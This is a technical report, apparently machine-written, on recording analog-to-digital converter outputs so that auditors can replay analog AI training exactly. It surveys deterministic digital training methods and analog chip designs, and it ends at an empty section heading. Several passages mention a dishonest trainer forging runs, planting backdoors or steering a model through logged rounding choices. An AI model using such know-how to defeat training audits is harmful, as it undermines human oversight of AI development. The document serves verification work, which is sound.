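# Recording converter outputs to make analog training replayable in the digital domain

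## What does it mean to record an analog chip's outputs and replay the rest?

Analog AI chips multiply matrices, the main computation in a neural network, using physical quantities such as current, charge or light instead of binary logic. They can save a lot of energy, but physical noise makes every run differ slightly. This is a problem for checking how a developer trained a model, because the most direct check is to repeat the training and compare the numbers. On an analog chip, the numbers will differ even if the developer was honest.

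One possible remedy is to record the outputs of the analog-to-digital converters (ADCs), the circuits that turn each physical quantity leaving the analog part of the chip into an integer. If the party running the training (the trainer) keeps those integers, the party checking it (the auditor) can take them as given and recompute the digital work that follows exactly. The converter log is the ordered record of the integers from a training run, together with the settings needed to interpret them. Replay means recomputing the digital part of training with integers from the log instead of fresh readings from the chip.

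### A training step

A neural network is a chain of layers. Most of a layer's computation is multiplying a list of numbers, the input vector x, by a table of adjustable numbers, the weight matrix W. Training sets the weights over many small steps. In the forward pass of each step, the layers turn an example into an output. A loss function then measures the gap between that output and the desired answer, the target, as a single number. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first to find the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change with each weight. The update then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far.

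For a single layer, the forward pass computes y = Wx. If δ is the error at the layer's output, the backward pass computes Wᵀδ, using the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, to propagate the error to the previous layer. The gradient for W is δxᵀ, a matrix whose entries are each one error times one input. The trainer averages this matrix over a batch of examples, and an optimizer such as AdamW, which keeps running averages of earlier gradients, turns the result into a weight update. Each step starts from the weights and running averages of the previous step, so a small difference in one step carries into later ones.

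### Inside the analog core

The analog core is the part of the chip between the input and output converters, and it can compute the two products that involve W. It consists of tiles, each an analog array that holds a block of the weight matrix and has R input rows and C output columns. In the common electrical design, a small device sits at each crossing of a row and a column, and its conductance (how easily it passes current) represents one weight. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each input number into a voltage on a row. The current through each device equals voltage times conductance (Ohm's law), and the currents in a column add up (Kirchhoff's law), so the total current in each column is one entry of the product. All the columns produce their entries at once. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) then outputs an integer for each column, called the converter code. The physical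 step between adjacent codes is the least significant bit (LSB).

Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Analog Training Scale*, write the whole path as one formula, which in slightly simplified symbols is:

y = s · a · ADC[(Ŵ − Ŵ₀) · DAC(x/a) + ξ]

Ŵ holds the conductances. A conductance cannot be negative, so the design subtracts a reference array, Ŵ₀, to represent negative weights. The number a scales the input to fit the DAC's range, and s converts conductances back into weights. ADC[…] is the converter code times the LSB. Both a and s are digital numbers, and a code can't be interpreted without them, so the log must include settings as well as codes. The term ξ is the circuit noise.

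Only some of the errors in this formula make a run unrepeatable. The converters round their inputs and clip values outside their range, but the same input always gives the same result. A device whose conductance is slightly off also gives the same wrong product every time, though its conductance may drift over longer periods. The noise ξ differs from one reading to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a standard deviation of half an LSB and is independent between columns, and that each column's true current corresponds exactly to an ADC code. Each ADC then outputs the right code about 68 percent of the time, and the chance that all 256 columns of a tile do so in a single reading is less than one in 10⁴⁰.

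### Checking a run by repeating it

In verification by re-execution, the trainer gives the auditor the code, the data in order, the random seeds and some checkpoints, which are saved copies of the full training state. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, runs the same steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The stretch between two consecutive checkpoints is called a segment, and an auditor who cannot repeat the whole run can re-run a few segments instead.

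Several proposals for overseeing AI depend on a check of this kind. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally log snapshots of a model's weights. Inspectors would then confirm that retraining from the developer's stored transcript reproduces those snapshots. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for rules between states, one of which would use physically secured chips to test whether declared work is reproducible. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) considers a commercial case, in which a client pays a company to train a model and worries that the company might poison the data, plant a backdoor or cut the training short.

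Digital chips also produce mismatches, mostly because different machines add floating-point numbers in different orders. A trainer can largely control these mismatches, whereas no setting on an analog chip fixes ξ. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* reports that digital AI inference gave bit-exact results (identical in every bit) in nearly all cases when the settings stayed fixed.

An auditor could accept a near match instead, but a tolerance wide enough for the noise in an honest run also leaves room for a dishonest trainer to make changes. Srivastava and colleagues note that other researchers have shown how to forge runs under schemes that compare weights approximately. With a converter log, the auditor could again require an exact match, at least for the digital part of the work.

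### A worked example

As an example, consider a single layer with two inputs and two outputs. Its weights are [[0.5, −0.25], [1.0, 0.75]], the input is (1, 2) and the target is (0, 2). The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, so the error δ is the output minus the target. The learning rate is 0.1, and one LSB of the converter equals 0.1 in the output.

Ideal arithmetic gives 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0 in the first column and 1.0 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5 in the second. A noiseless converter would output codes 0 and 25. Here noise shifts each reading by one step, so the converter outputs codes 1 and 24. The trainer logs these two codes, and its digital logic uses the corresponding values, 0.1 and 2.4, from then on.

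| | Replay from the log | Auditor without the log |
|---|---|---|
| Output | (0.1, 2.4) | (0, 2.5) |
| Error δ | (0.1, 0.4) | (0, 0.5) |
| Gradient δxᵀ | [[0.1, 0.2], [0.4, 0.8]] | [[0, 0], [0.5, 1.0]] |
| New weights | [[0.49, −0.27], [0.96, 0.67]] | [[0.5, −0.25], [0.95, 0.65]] |

The replay gives exactly the trainer's new weights. An auditor who assumes ideal arithmetic gets all four weights wrong, although nobody has cheated or miscalculated. A second analog chip would not help. If its converter happened to output codes 0 and 26, the new weights would be [[0.5, −0.25], [0.94, 0.63]], which match neither column of the table. The gap persists into the next step. For the same input, the trainer's weights now give an ideal output of (−0.05, 2.30), while the weights computed without the log give (0, 2.25).

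This example is simpler than a real run in two ways. First, if there were another layer underneath, the trainer would also send the error backward through the tile, with an ideal result of (0.45, 0.275), and log the codes for that reading. Second, the decimals above are exact, whereas a real auditor must also reproduce the trainer's digital rounding to get a bit-exact match. The replay confirms that codes 1 and 24 lead to these weights, but it cannot confirm that the tile produced those codes.

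### Fixing the log in advance

A trainer who could edit the log after learning which segment the auditor had picked could make a bad run look good. To prevent this, the trainer can publish a commitment beforehand, which fixes the data without revealing it. The commitment is made with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string and gives an unrelated string if even one bit changes. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes a way to audit language models, describes the usual method, which is to hash the data together with a random number. Without the random number, anyone could work out two codes from a 9-bit converter by trying all 262,144 combinations. To commit to many records at once, the trainer can build a Merkle tree by hashing each record, then repeatedly hashing the hashes in pairs until a single root remains. The root commits to every record, and the trainer can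 open one record out of a million by showing that record and about 20 other hashes. Srivastava and colleagues store checkpoints in such a tree, so that two parties whose roots differ can search down it for the first checkpoint on which they disagree. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) says that committing to a computation takes much less overhead than proving cryptographically that all of it was correct, and suggests hashing data as it passes through network cards or programmable chips, off the main processor's critical path.

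### How far analog chips are used for training

In late 2026 analog hardware is used mainly for inference, the running of a finished model, and very little for training. Developers usually train the model on digital machines and copy the weights across. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains this partly by the volume of inference, which repeats with every query and at scale can account for more than 90 percent of total energy and cost. Another reason is that training adjusts weights billions or trillions of times, and that much switching degrades the memory devices, according to IBM Research's *New algorithms open possibilities for training AI models on analog chips*.

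The commercial chips fit this pattern. Peddie's *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (2026) reports that EnCharge has published no shipment, price or benchmark figures for its EN100, an accelerator for laptops, workstations and edge systems. According to Peddie's *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (2026), TetraMem's MLX300, whose design the company had just finished in October 2026, holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights and targets audio, vision and small language models. One new product, Anatrix's AX100, does touch on training. It solves matrix equations, and Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) reports company experiments in which the method cut the computation needed to update parameters by 92 percent for one model and 56 percent for another.

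Researchers have trained networks on real analog devices, but the networks were small. *Analog Alchemy* (2024) describes a recurrent spiking network trained with the hardware in the loop, with all its weights on HERMES, a chip with 256 × 256 arrays of phase-change memory. *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training* (Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim, 2025) reports a photonic chip that runs the backward pass itself, though *Beyond Silicon* (2026) finds that most photonic networks are still trained on digital machines.

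Results for larger models come from simulation. Wu and colleagues report that most studies of iterative analog training stop at a few million parameters. Their own largest model has 123.6 million, and they trained it in a simulator calibrated to measured devices, with 16-bit DACs and 9-bit ADCs. At every size they tried, the loss was somewhat higher than with digital training. Some researchers doubt that training from scratch is the right goal. *Lock-in EP* (2026) presents an analog training method and recommends it mainly for correcting a digitally trained model after it moves onto imperfect hardware. For now, a converter log could cover small experiments or corrections of that kind, but logging a frontier-scale analog run would need hardware that nobody has demonstrated.

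Converters are part of what holds analog training back. Ulmann and colleagues describe an "ADC wall", where conversion can take more energy and chip area than the analog computation it serves. An ideal accelerator would stay analog from layer to layer and digitize only the final output. Backpropagation makes that difficult because analog circuits for it introduce errors into the gradients. The usual fix is to compute activations and their derivatives digitally, which puts converters between every pair of layers. These converters add energy use and chip area, but they help an auditor because the trainer can record a value at every conversion. The design of Wu and colleagues suits replay well because the tiles do the forward and backward products, while the gradients and the optimizer stay digital. If designers reduce the conversion overhead by removing converters, an auditor will have fewer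 values to work from.

### Precedents

No published work appears to have built or proposed a system that records converter outputs so that an auditor can replay analog training. The case for doing so has to rest on related results and on reasoning from how the chips work.

Laboratories routinely record analog signals. *An analog-electronic implementation of a harmonic oscillator recurrent neural network* (2025) describes a data logger that captures the voltages of all four nodes of a small network, though for measurement rather than audit. There is also a precedent for making hardware records tamper-evident. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) link benchmark measurements from digital accelerators by hashes so that a reader can check them independently. *Experimental evaluation of digitally-verifiable photonic computing for blockchain and cryptocurrency* (2022)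 is closer to the analog problem. In that scheme, a photonic chip multiplies a matrix, a comparator reduces each output to a single bit, and a digital machine can verify the hash of the bits. Noise is unlikely to change such coarse outputs, but they discard most of the detail that training normally uses.

The most similar method comes from digital training. Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer compute in higher precision than the final model needed, round the intermediate results, and record the rounding direction where two machines might disagree. An auditor with a different type of GPU copied those decisions and reproduced the training exactly, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. A converter log also records what an auditor can't reproduce, but it has to supply whole readings instead of rounding directions. The digital auditor recomputes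 every value and uses the record only to choose the rounding direction in ambiguous cases, so a false entry can move a number by about one rounding step. That limit doesn't apply to analog training, because the auditor has to take the whole reading from the trainer.

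## How exactly can digital training be replayed today?

A converter log is useful only if the auditor can reproduce, bit for bit, the digital arithmetic that follows the converters, including scaling, activation functions, gradients and the optimizer. How hard this is depends on the auditor's hardware. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between determinism and reproducibility. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, and reproducible if it gives the same bits on different hardware, such as a CPU and a GPU. Researchers have now achieved both for digital training, but the overhead varies widely.

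### Why digital results differ

Most mismatches come from rounding. A floating-point number has a limited number of significant digits, so a computer rounds after almost every addition, and the total depends on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in the 16-bit format FP16, with 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two and then the third gives 1. Adding the last two first gives −65,503, which rounds to −65,504 in FP16, so the total is 0.

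A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on which routine, or kernel, the software uses. The software chooses the kernel based on the size of the matrices, the chip and the library version. Splitting a model over more GPUs also changes which numbers get added together first. Some kernels use atomic additions, where each thread adds its contribution to a shared total as soon as it is ready, so the order can change between runs even on the same chip. The usual fix is to write kernels that always add in the same order, but these are often slower.

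Gensyn, the company behind Open-1B, wrote a library called RepOps that gives identical results on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. It fixes the order of every sum and also deals with some smaller causes:

| Cause | Why results differ | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fused multiply-add | Compilers sometimes merge a × b + c into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice | Always round twice |
| Subnormal numbers | Apple GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default | Replace them with zero everywhere |
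| Random numbers | The same seed gives different sequences on different chips | Compute each number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence |
| Averages | CPUs divide, while NVIDIA GPUs multiply by the reciprocal, which can round differently | Always multiply by a reciprocal computed in advance |

The auditor must also process the same examples in the same order. Ordinary data loaders change the order when the number of GPUs changes. For Open-1B, Gensyn instead derived a single numbered sequence of text windows from the seed and the list of data files. The GPUs take windows from this sequence in turn, so adding GPUs changes which GPU loads a window but not the window's place in the sequence.

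Communication between machines also causes mismatches, because the GPUs have to add their gradients together. NVIDIA's standard communication library sets the order of these additions based on the cluster's layout, and an auditor with one machine can't copy that layout. Gensyn's replacement separates moving the data from adding it. Within a machine, the GPUs exchange pieces of the gradient and then add them in a fixed order. Between machines, the software adds gradients in pairs, then adds the pairs' totals in pairs, and so on. An auditor can repeat the additions in the same order on one device.

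### The Open-1B run

Open-1B is a language model with 1.61 billion parameters that Gensyn released in September 2026. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens (pieces of text) with 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The run took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days of active training. Engineering problems interrupted it six times. Each time, Gensyn restarted from the latest checkpoint and compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from before the interruption.

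Gensyn published a checkpoint every 100 steps, and during training the software hashed the data, weights, optimizer values and gradients at every step. To audit a step, a program does the work of all 48 GPUs one after another on a single device, adds up the gradients in the same order as the cluster did, applies the optimizer and compares the result with the published run. The program supports NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips, and x86 and ARM processors. For most of the run, a step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, so a single H100 would need roughly 20 minutes at the same efficiency. To audit a step halfway between two checkpoints, an auditor presumably also has to replay the 50 or so steps since the earlier checkpoint.

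Replaying the whole run this way isn't practical for one person, so Gensyn wants many auditors to certify individual steps. If two parties disagree, Gensyn's *Verde* protocol finds the first step and operation where their results differ, and a referee recomputes only that operation.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Open-1B report doesn't include a replay on a different number of devices, so the case for auditing a cluster's work on one machine rests on the design and the released tools, not on a measured audit. Gensyn also describes RepOps as proprietary, which may leave outside auditors relying on the trainer's own software.

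The run took a lot of computing time for its size. Donaghy and colleagues compared the Open-1B software with the same model in standard PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework. The slowdowns below exclude hashing. The third column covers only the step that adds gradients across machines, and the last column shows the share of time spent on hashing when it is switched on.

| GPUs | Slowdown against PyTorch | Slowdown of adding gradients between machines | Share of time spent hashing |
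|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.8× | not applicable | 4.9% |
| 16 | 6.5× | 1.13× | 9.3% |
| 32 | 5.8× | 1.59× | 16.7% |
| 48 | 5.2× | 3.54× | 21.4% |

The overall gap narrows with more GPUs because PyTorch loses more of its speed to the slow network. The hash takes about 6 seconds per step at every scale, so its share of the step time grows as the rest of the step gets faster. Gensyn ran the hashing on the host processor, which meant copying data off the GPUs, and expects hashing on the GPUs to remove nearly all of this time.

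The slowdown would have been worse without 8-bit arithmetic. With the 16-bit format BF16, RepOps was 12 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. Open-1B instead multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products as 32-bit integers. Integer addition doesn't round, so the order of addition doesn't change the result. Converter codes are also integers, so a trainer who needs to combine codes from several tiles could get the same benefit by adding them before converting to floating point, as long as the tiles share a scale.

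Quality also suffered. By the end of training, the loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a BF16 comparison run. Because of the overhead and limited resources, Gensyn trained Open-1B on only a tenth as many tokens as were used for OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model. Open-1B scores lower on most of the benchmarks the two models share.

### Cheaper exact replay

An auditor who has the same type of GPU can avoid most of this overhead. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on matching hardware, using deterministic kernels that made steps take 13 to 77 percent longer. The slowdown depends heavily on the software. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2 percent for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, while *Kernel Contracts* (2026) cites a throughput loss of up to 37.9 percent for a deterministic backward pass through attention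 layers.

Training can be deterministic even at the largest scales. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, is deterministic from end to end. But these guarantees are often narrow. With PyTorch's deterministic mode, for example, results are guaranteed to match only on the same release and platform, so the auditor needs to keep the original software as well as the right chip.

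Across vendors, a fixed order of addition isn't enough, because AMD and NVIDIA chips round intermediate results differently in low-precision multiplication. CertiSum, the newest of these systems, gets around this by making sure that the sums don't need intermediate rounding at all. It works with MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which the products in a sum are whole multiples of a common unit. If aₖ and bₖ are the inputs in whole units, the condition is:

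Σ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

The chips add these products in the 32-bit format FP32, which holds 24 significant bits. When the condition is met, every partial sum fits, so any order gives the same total on either vendor's chip. The system also checks that no value is too large or too small for the format. CertiSum avoids computing the full sum of absolute values each time by calculating an easily computed upper limit while converting the inputs to 4 bits. If the limit is low enough, it keeps the chip's fast result. Otherwise, it tries tighter limits or recomputes the sum exactly. On one dataset of educational web text, 99.2 percent of the outputs needed no more than 24 bits.

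Rhyner and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. The losses, final weights and optimizer values matched bit for bit. With the vendors' ordinary kernels, the losses differed from the start, typically by about 1 percent and by as much as 20 percent. At larger input sizes, exact matching made each step take 11.8 to 60.5 percent longer. The runs were short and used at most four GPUs, so it's still unclear how much the method would slow training on a large cluster.

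### Imitating the original chip

The auditor can instead imitate the chip, which leaves the trainer's software unchanged. Badash and colleagues did this for Tensor Cores, the parts of NVIDIA GPUs that multiply matrices. NVIDIA doesn't publish exactly how they round, so the researchers fed them small matrices designed to reveal it. In one test, two large products cancelled out, and whether a tiny third product survived showed how many bits the chip keeps.

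Researchers found that NVIDIA's Ampere chips, such as the A100, add eight products to the running total together, then add the next eight. The newer Hopper chips, such as the H100, add all sixteen at once and keep 25 bits instead of 24. Both cut off extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

The researchers turned these findings into a CPU simulator for Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace chips, covering FP16, BF16 and 8-bit floating point (FP8). It matched the hardware exactly on 100,000 random 16 × 16 matrix multiplications. But it took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which an H100 can do in less than a millisecond. Badash and colleagues have left building the simulator into a complete model for future work.

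Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, extended this approach to whole language models, but only for inference. Cankaya first ran unmodified inference software on several types of NVIDIA GPU and found that repeated runs matched exactly under fixed conditions, except for a few models with integer weights, whose kernels used atomic additions. Separate A100 cards also gave identical outputs.

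Cankaya then built a CPU emulator for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. This meant copying many small details, including a 4 GB table of the GPU's outputs for every possible 32-bit input to one exponential function. The emulator matched the feed-forward blocks bit for bit on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In a 4,000-token test of the attention block, it matched all 71 million intermediate values.

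An auditor using this method needs to know the GPU model, the exact weights, how the trainer split the model between GPUs, all software versions and the batch size of each forward pass. Most of these stay the same throughout a run, so recording them takes very little space. The emulator doesn't yet cover the backward pass or the summing of gradients across GPUs, where atomic additions are more common. Nobody appears to have emulated a complete training step this way. The designer of a hybrid analog chip could make emulation easier by publishing exactly how the chip's digital part rounds.

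### Logging the rounding decisions

The closest precedent for a converter log is the log of rounding directions in Srivastava and colleagues' method. The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit precision (FP64) and then rounds the output to FP32. Two types of GPU may compute slightly different FP64 values, but these usually round to the same FP32 number. The results differ only when the FP64 values fall on opposite sides of a midpoint between two neighboring FP32 numbers, so one rounds up and the other rounds down.

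For each output, the trainer logs a 0 if it rounded down, a 2 if it rounded up, or a 1 for "ignore". The auditor rounds each output independently and changes its result only if the log has a 0 or 2 showing that the trainer rounded in the opposite direction.

The "ignore" entry prevents false corrections. Suppose the trainer's value is slightly above an FP32 number and the auditor's is slightly below it. Both round to that number, but the trainer rounds down and the auditor rounds up. If the auditor copied the trainer's direction, it would get the next lower FP32 number, which is wrong.

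To avoid this, the trainer writes 0 or 2 only if rounding moves the value by more than a threshold, τ. Rounding to the nearest number never moves a value by more than half the gap between adjacent FP32 numbers, so a threshold close to 0.5 gaps limits these entries to values very near a midpoint. Srivastava and colleagues searched for the best threshold for each kind of layer and found 0.305 gaps for convolutions, 0.465 for linear layers and 0.499 for normalization. If values are spread evenly between FP32 numbers, about 39, 7 and 0.2 percent of entries, respectively, would be 0 or 2.

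Five three-valued entries fit in one byte, because they have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations and a byte has 256 values. Each entry therefore takes 1.6 bits, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.58. This packing reduced the log for one training step from 456 to 105 MB for the image model ResNet-50, and from 92 to 22 MB for the language model GPT-2.

The auditor needed almost none of this data, making about 25 corrections per step for ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2, or roughly one for every 18 million and 4 million entries, respectively. The log is large because the trainer can't predict which few entries the auditor's GPU will need. Dropping another five bits when rounding eliminated corrections in these tests. In an unoptimized prototype, rounding and logging made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times slower than the original training.

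A dishonest trainer could try to log rounding directions that lead to a preferred model. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use and can find the n values where the auditor would accept rounding in either direction. That trainer could choose among 2ⁿ possible models. But all of them would come from the agreed data and settings, so the researchers argue that the trainer couldn't insert an arbitrary backdoor.

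They also measured how much these differences matter. The weights of models trained on different GPUs were a distance of 1.1 apart, compared with 133 for models trained on the data in a different order. A client who would accept any random data order is therefore unlikely to object to a model that differs only in its rounding.

This argument is reasonable but not a proof, because the measured distance comes from honest differences between GPUs rather than from a trainer deliberately choosing each direction. At 25 corrections per step, a trainer would have around two million choices over the full ResNet-50 run of about 78,000 steps. Each choice changes a value only slightly, but nobody has shown how much a trainer could achieve by combining them. Srivastava and colleagues leave this question to future work.

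### Why analog noise needs a fuller log

Analog noise is much larger, relative to the gap between rounded values, than the differences between GPUs. If values are spread evenly, the chance that a small disturbance changes a rounded value is about the disturbance's average size divided by that gap. One correction in 18 million therefore suggests that the two GPUs differed by about an 18-millionth of a gap on average.

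For an ADC, the gap is one LSB. Noise with a standard deviation of only a tenth of an LSB would change about 8 percent of the codes from their noiseless values, and the chance of leaving all 256 columns of a tile unchanged would be less than one in a billion. The codes would need as few corrections as ResNet-50 only if the noise were less than a ten-millionth of an LSB. Designers have little reason to make the LSB that large compared with the noise, because the converter would then discard most of the detail in the signal.

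The trainer also can't use a threshold to find the doubtful readings. In the digital scheme, the trainer has the FP64 value and can see how close it was to a midpoint. An ADC outputs only the code, not where the current fell within the step. Even if the trainer knew that, the auditor would need a separate estimate of the current to round, which would require knowing the conductance of every device very precisely.

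Without such an estimate, the auditor needs the complete code for every reading. In Wu and colleagues' design, that is 9 bits per reading before compression, compared with 1.6 bits per entry in the rounding log.

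## Which parts of analog training can be recomputed from the log?

Which parts can be recomputed depends on where the weights are stored. Some designs keep them in digital memory and use the analog core only for multiplication, so a replay produces the exact weights of the trained model. Other designs store and update the weights inside the analog array, so a replay produces the exact instructions the digital side sent to the array, but not the resulting weights. The same condition for exact replay applies to both.

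### The condition for exact replay

An auditor can replay a segment exactly under three conditions:

1. The auditor has the program, the training data and the trainer's full digital state at the start of the segment.
2. The log holds every value that entered the digital side from the analog side, in the order in which the program used them.
3. The digital operations are bit-exact on the auditor's machine.

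The proof is by induction. The trainer's and auditor's digital states match at the start, and no operation can make them differ. Let Sₖ be the trainer's digital state after k operations. It includes everything in digital memory, such as activations, optimizer values and the state of the random-number generator. Let S′ₖ be the auditor's digital state at the same point.

At the start, S′₀ = S₀ by condition 1. Now suppose that S′ₖ = Sₖ. The state determines which operation comes next, so the trainer and the auditor perform the same one. There are two possibilities:

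- The operation is purely digital, so Sₖ₊₁ = f(Sₖ). The auditor applies the same function to the same state and gets the same bits, by condition 3.
- The operation reads a converter, so Sₖ₊₁ = g(Sₖ, c), where c is the new code. The auditor takes the same c from the log, by condition 2, and again gets the same bits.

Either way S′ₖ₊₁ = Sₖ₊₁, so the states match after every operation.

The auditor can also recompute everything the digital side sends to the analog core, including the DAC inputs and the pulses that change the weights, because the program computes them from its state. The proof doesn't use the conductances, because they affect the digital state only through the codes. The auditor therefore doesn't need to know them, but the replay doesn't recover them either.

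The proof fails if even one value is missing, because the auditor has nothing to put in its place. Tiles work in parallel and may finish at slightly different times, so each entry also needs a label for its tile, column, pass and training step to keep the values in order. If the program recalibrates the chip when a clock or temperature sensor reaches some value, the log must include those readings too, because they come from outside the digital state.

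### What the log needs besides codes

The log must include the range of each converter and any calibration constants. In *Mixed-precision deep learning based on computational memory*, Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020) calibrated an 8-bit ADC against reference resistors on the chip. Such constants come from measurements, so the trainer has to log them again after every recalibration. The auditor can recompute a scale that the software derives from digital values, such as the largest input in a vector.

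The trainer has to log the seed of any generator that creates random pulses, just like the seed of the one that shuffles the data. A physical noise source has no seed, so the trainer would have to log every bit of its output.

The auditor also needs a map from the network to the chip, showing which block of which weight matrix each tile holds and, where a pair of devices represents one weight, which device counts as positive. Software sometimes chooses this map at random. In *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop*, Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues (2017) placed their network's neurons randomly on eight chips.

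The readings a chip takes while programming weights are easy to overlook. A chip can set a device to a target conductance by program-and-verify, in which it applies a pulse, reads the device and adjusts the next pulse. Nandakumar and colleagues initialized their devices this way, changing the current after each reading until the conductance was close enough or the chip had tried 20 times. Each reading affects the next pulse, so an auditor can't reproduce the pulses without the readings. If a small controller beside the array runs this loop and never passes the readings on, the trainer can treat the loop as part of the analog core. The auditor then reproduces the target values but not the individual pulses.

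### Digital weights with an analog multiplier

The easiest design to audit keeps the weights in digital memory at high precision. The chip rounds them to the levels its analog devices support and loads them into the tiles. The tiles compute the forward and backward products, and digital logic performs every other operation.

The auditor can replay all the digital work, including the exact weights after every step. Loading errors change the products, and therefore the codes, but they don't build up, because each load starts again from the digital copy.

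In this design, the auditor recomputes the gradient and takes the results of the forward and backward passes from the log. Each of these three steps accounts for a third of the multiplications and additions in training, as Gokmen (2021) notes in *Enabling Training of Neural Networks on Noisy Hardware*, so the results of two thirds of the arithmetic come from the log.

Because this design constantly reloads weights, it is better suited to hardware whose weights can be set quickly and with little energy. Nest and Ernoult (2024), in *Towards training digitally-tied analog blocks via hybrid gradient computation*, argue that writing to resistive devices is so slow and uses so much energy that the weights should stay in place during computation.

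### Hardware in the loop

In hardware-in-the-loop training, the analog chip runs only the forward pass. Software records the chip's outputs and uses them to compute the backward pass and the weight updates.

Schmitt and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 on BrainScaleS, a system built from whole silicon wafers, each with 384 chips of analog neurons. Each neuron builds up a voltage and emits a spike when the voltage crosses a threshold. The chip sends out the spike as a time-stamped digital packet, so the threshold takes the place of an ADC.

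The network was tiny even for its time, with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 15 neurons and five outputs. It classified 10 × 10 pixel images of five handwritten digits. The researchers first trained an ordinary network in software, which reached 97 percent accuracy. They then rounded its weights to 4 bits plus a sign and loaded them onto the hardware, where the median accuracy fell to 72 percent. Calibration had reduced the differences between neurons but not removed them, partly because the stored analog settings varied slightly from trial to trial.

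To recover the accuracy, the researchers repeated the following loop:

1. Run 1,200 images through the hardware and record how often each neuron spikes.
2. Treat these firing rates as the outputs of the software network and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient in software and update the software weights.
4. Round the new weights and load them onto the hardware.

Accuracy returned to 95 percent after 40 rounds, according to *Pattern representation and recognition with accelerated analog neuromorphic systems* (Petrovici, Schmitt and colleagues, 2017).

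If the firing rates were logged, an auditor could replay steps 2 to 4 exactly, including every version of the weights. These steps make up two thirds of the matrix work. The software gradient was approximate because nobody knew the exact response of each analog neuron, but replay is still exact because the auditor only has to repeat the trainer's calculation.

The trainer could log every spike or only the rates. Logging every spike takes more space, but it lets the auditor check that the software counted the spikes correctly.

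### Mixed-precision training

Mixed-precision training leaves the weights in the analog array and changes them only occasionally. In the version by Nandakumar and colleagues, digital memory holds an accumulator χ for each weight. It collects small updates until they are large enough to be worth a pulse:

1. The tiles compute the forward and backward products.
2. Digital logic computes the gradient, multiplies it by the learning rate and adds the result to χ.
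3. If χ has reached ε, the average change that one pulse causes, the controller sends χ/ε pulses, rounded toward zero.
4. The controller subtracts ε from χ for each pulse it sent.

In the experiment, ε was 0.096. Suppose χ is 0.05 and the next update adds 0.06. The total of 0.11 is enough for one pulse, and 0.014 stays in the accumulator.

The controller doesn't check what the pulse did. The researchers used phase-change memory, in which a pulse raises a device's conductance by partly crystallizing a small region of material. The size of the change varies randomly and shrinks as the device approaches its maximum conductance. The conductance then drifts, and every new pulse restarts the drift. Training still works because errors in the weights show up in later products and the gradients partly correct them.

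An auditor can recompute the gradients, the accumulator, and the number, direction and destination of every pulse, but not the resulting weights. Multiplying the number of pulses by ε gives only the change the trainer intended.

The researchers tested the method on a network with 198,760 weights, each stored as the difference between two devices. The network reached 97.73 percent accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 98.30 percent for the same network in software. Their chip could read only one device at a time, so they copied the conductances into software and did the multiplications there. A log of those readings would have let an auditor recompute the multiplications as well. On a chip that multiplies inside the array, the log would contain only the products.

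Even in that experiment, the software copy of the weights was partly out of date. Reading one device took a microsecond, so reading all 397,520 would have taken about 0.4 seconds. So after each programming event, the researchers read the whole second layer but only 785 of the 196,250 weights in the first. A first-layer reading could be about 250 events old.

Every 100 images, they also used the readings to check for devices close to their maximum and decide whether to reset them. An auditor would need the same readings to reproduce those decisions.

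Computing the gradient digitally makes this design easy to audit but limits its speed. For a 512 × 512 matrix, each gradient involves 262,144 products. If the gradient is a third of the work and runs no faster than before, training as a whole can become at most three times faster. Gokmen similarly argues that such designs can't do much better than fully digital chips. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compute the gradient inside the array too.

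### Updating weights with pulses inside the array

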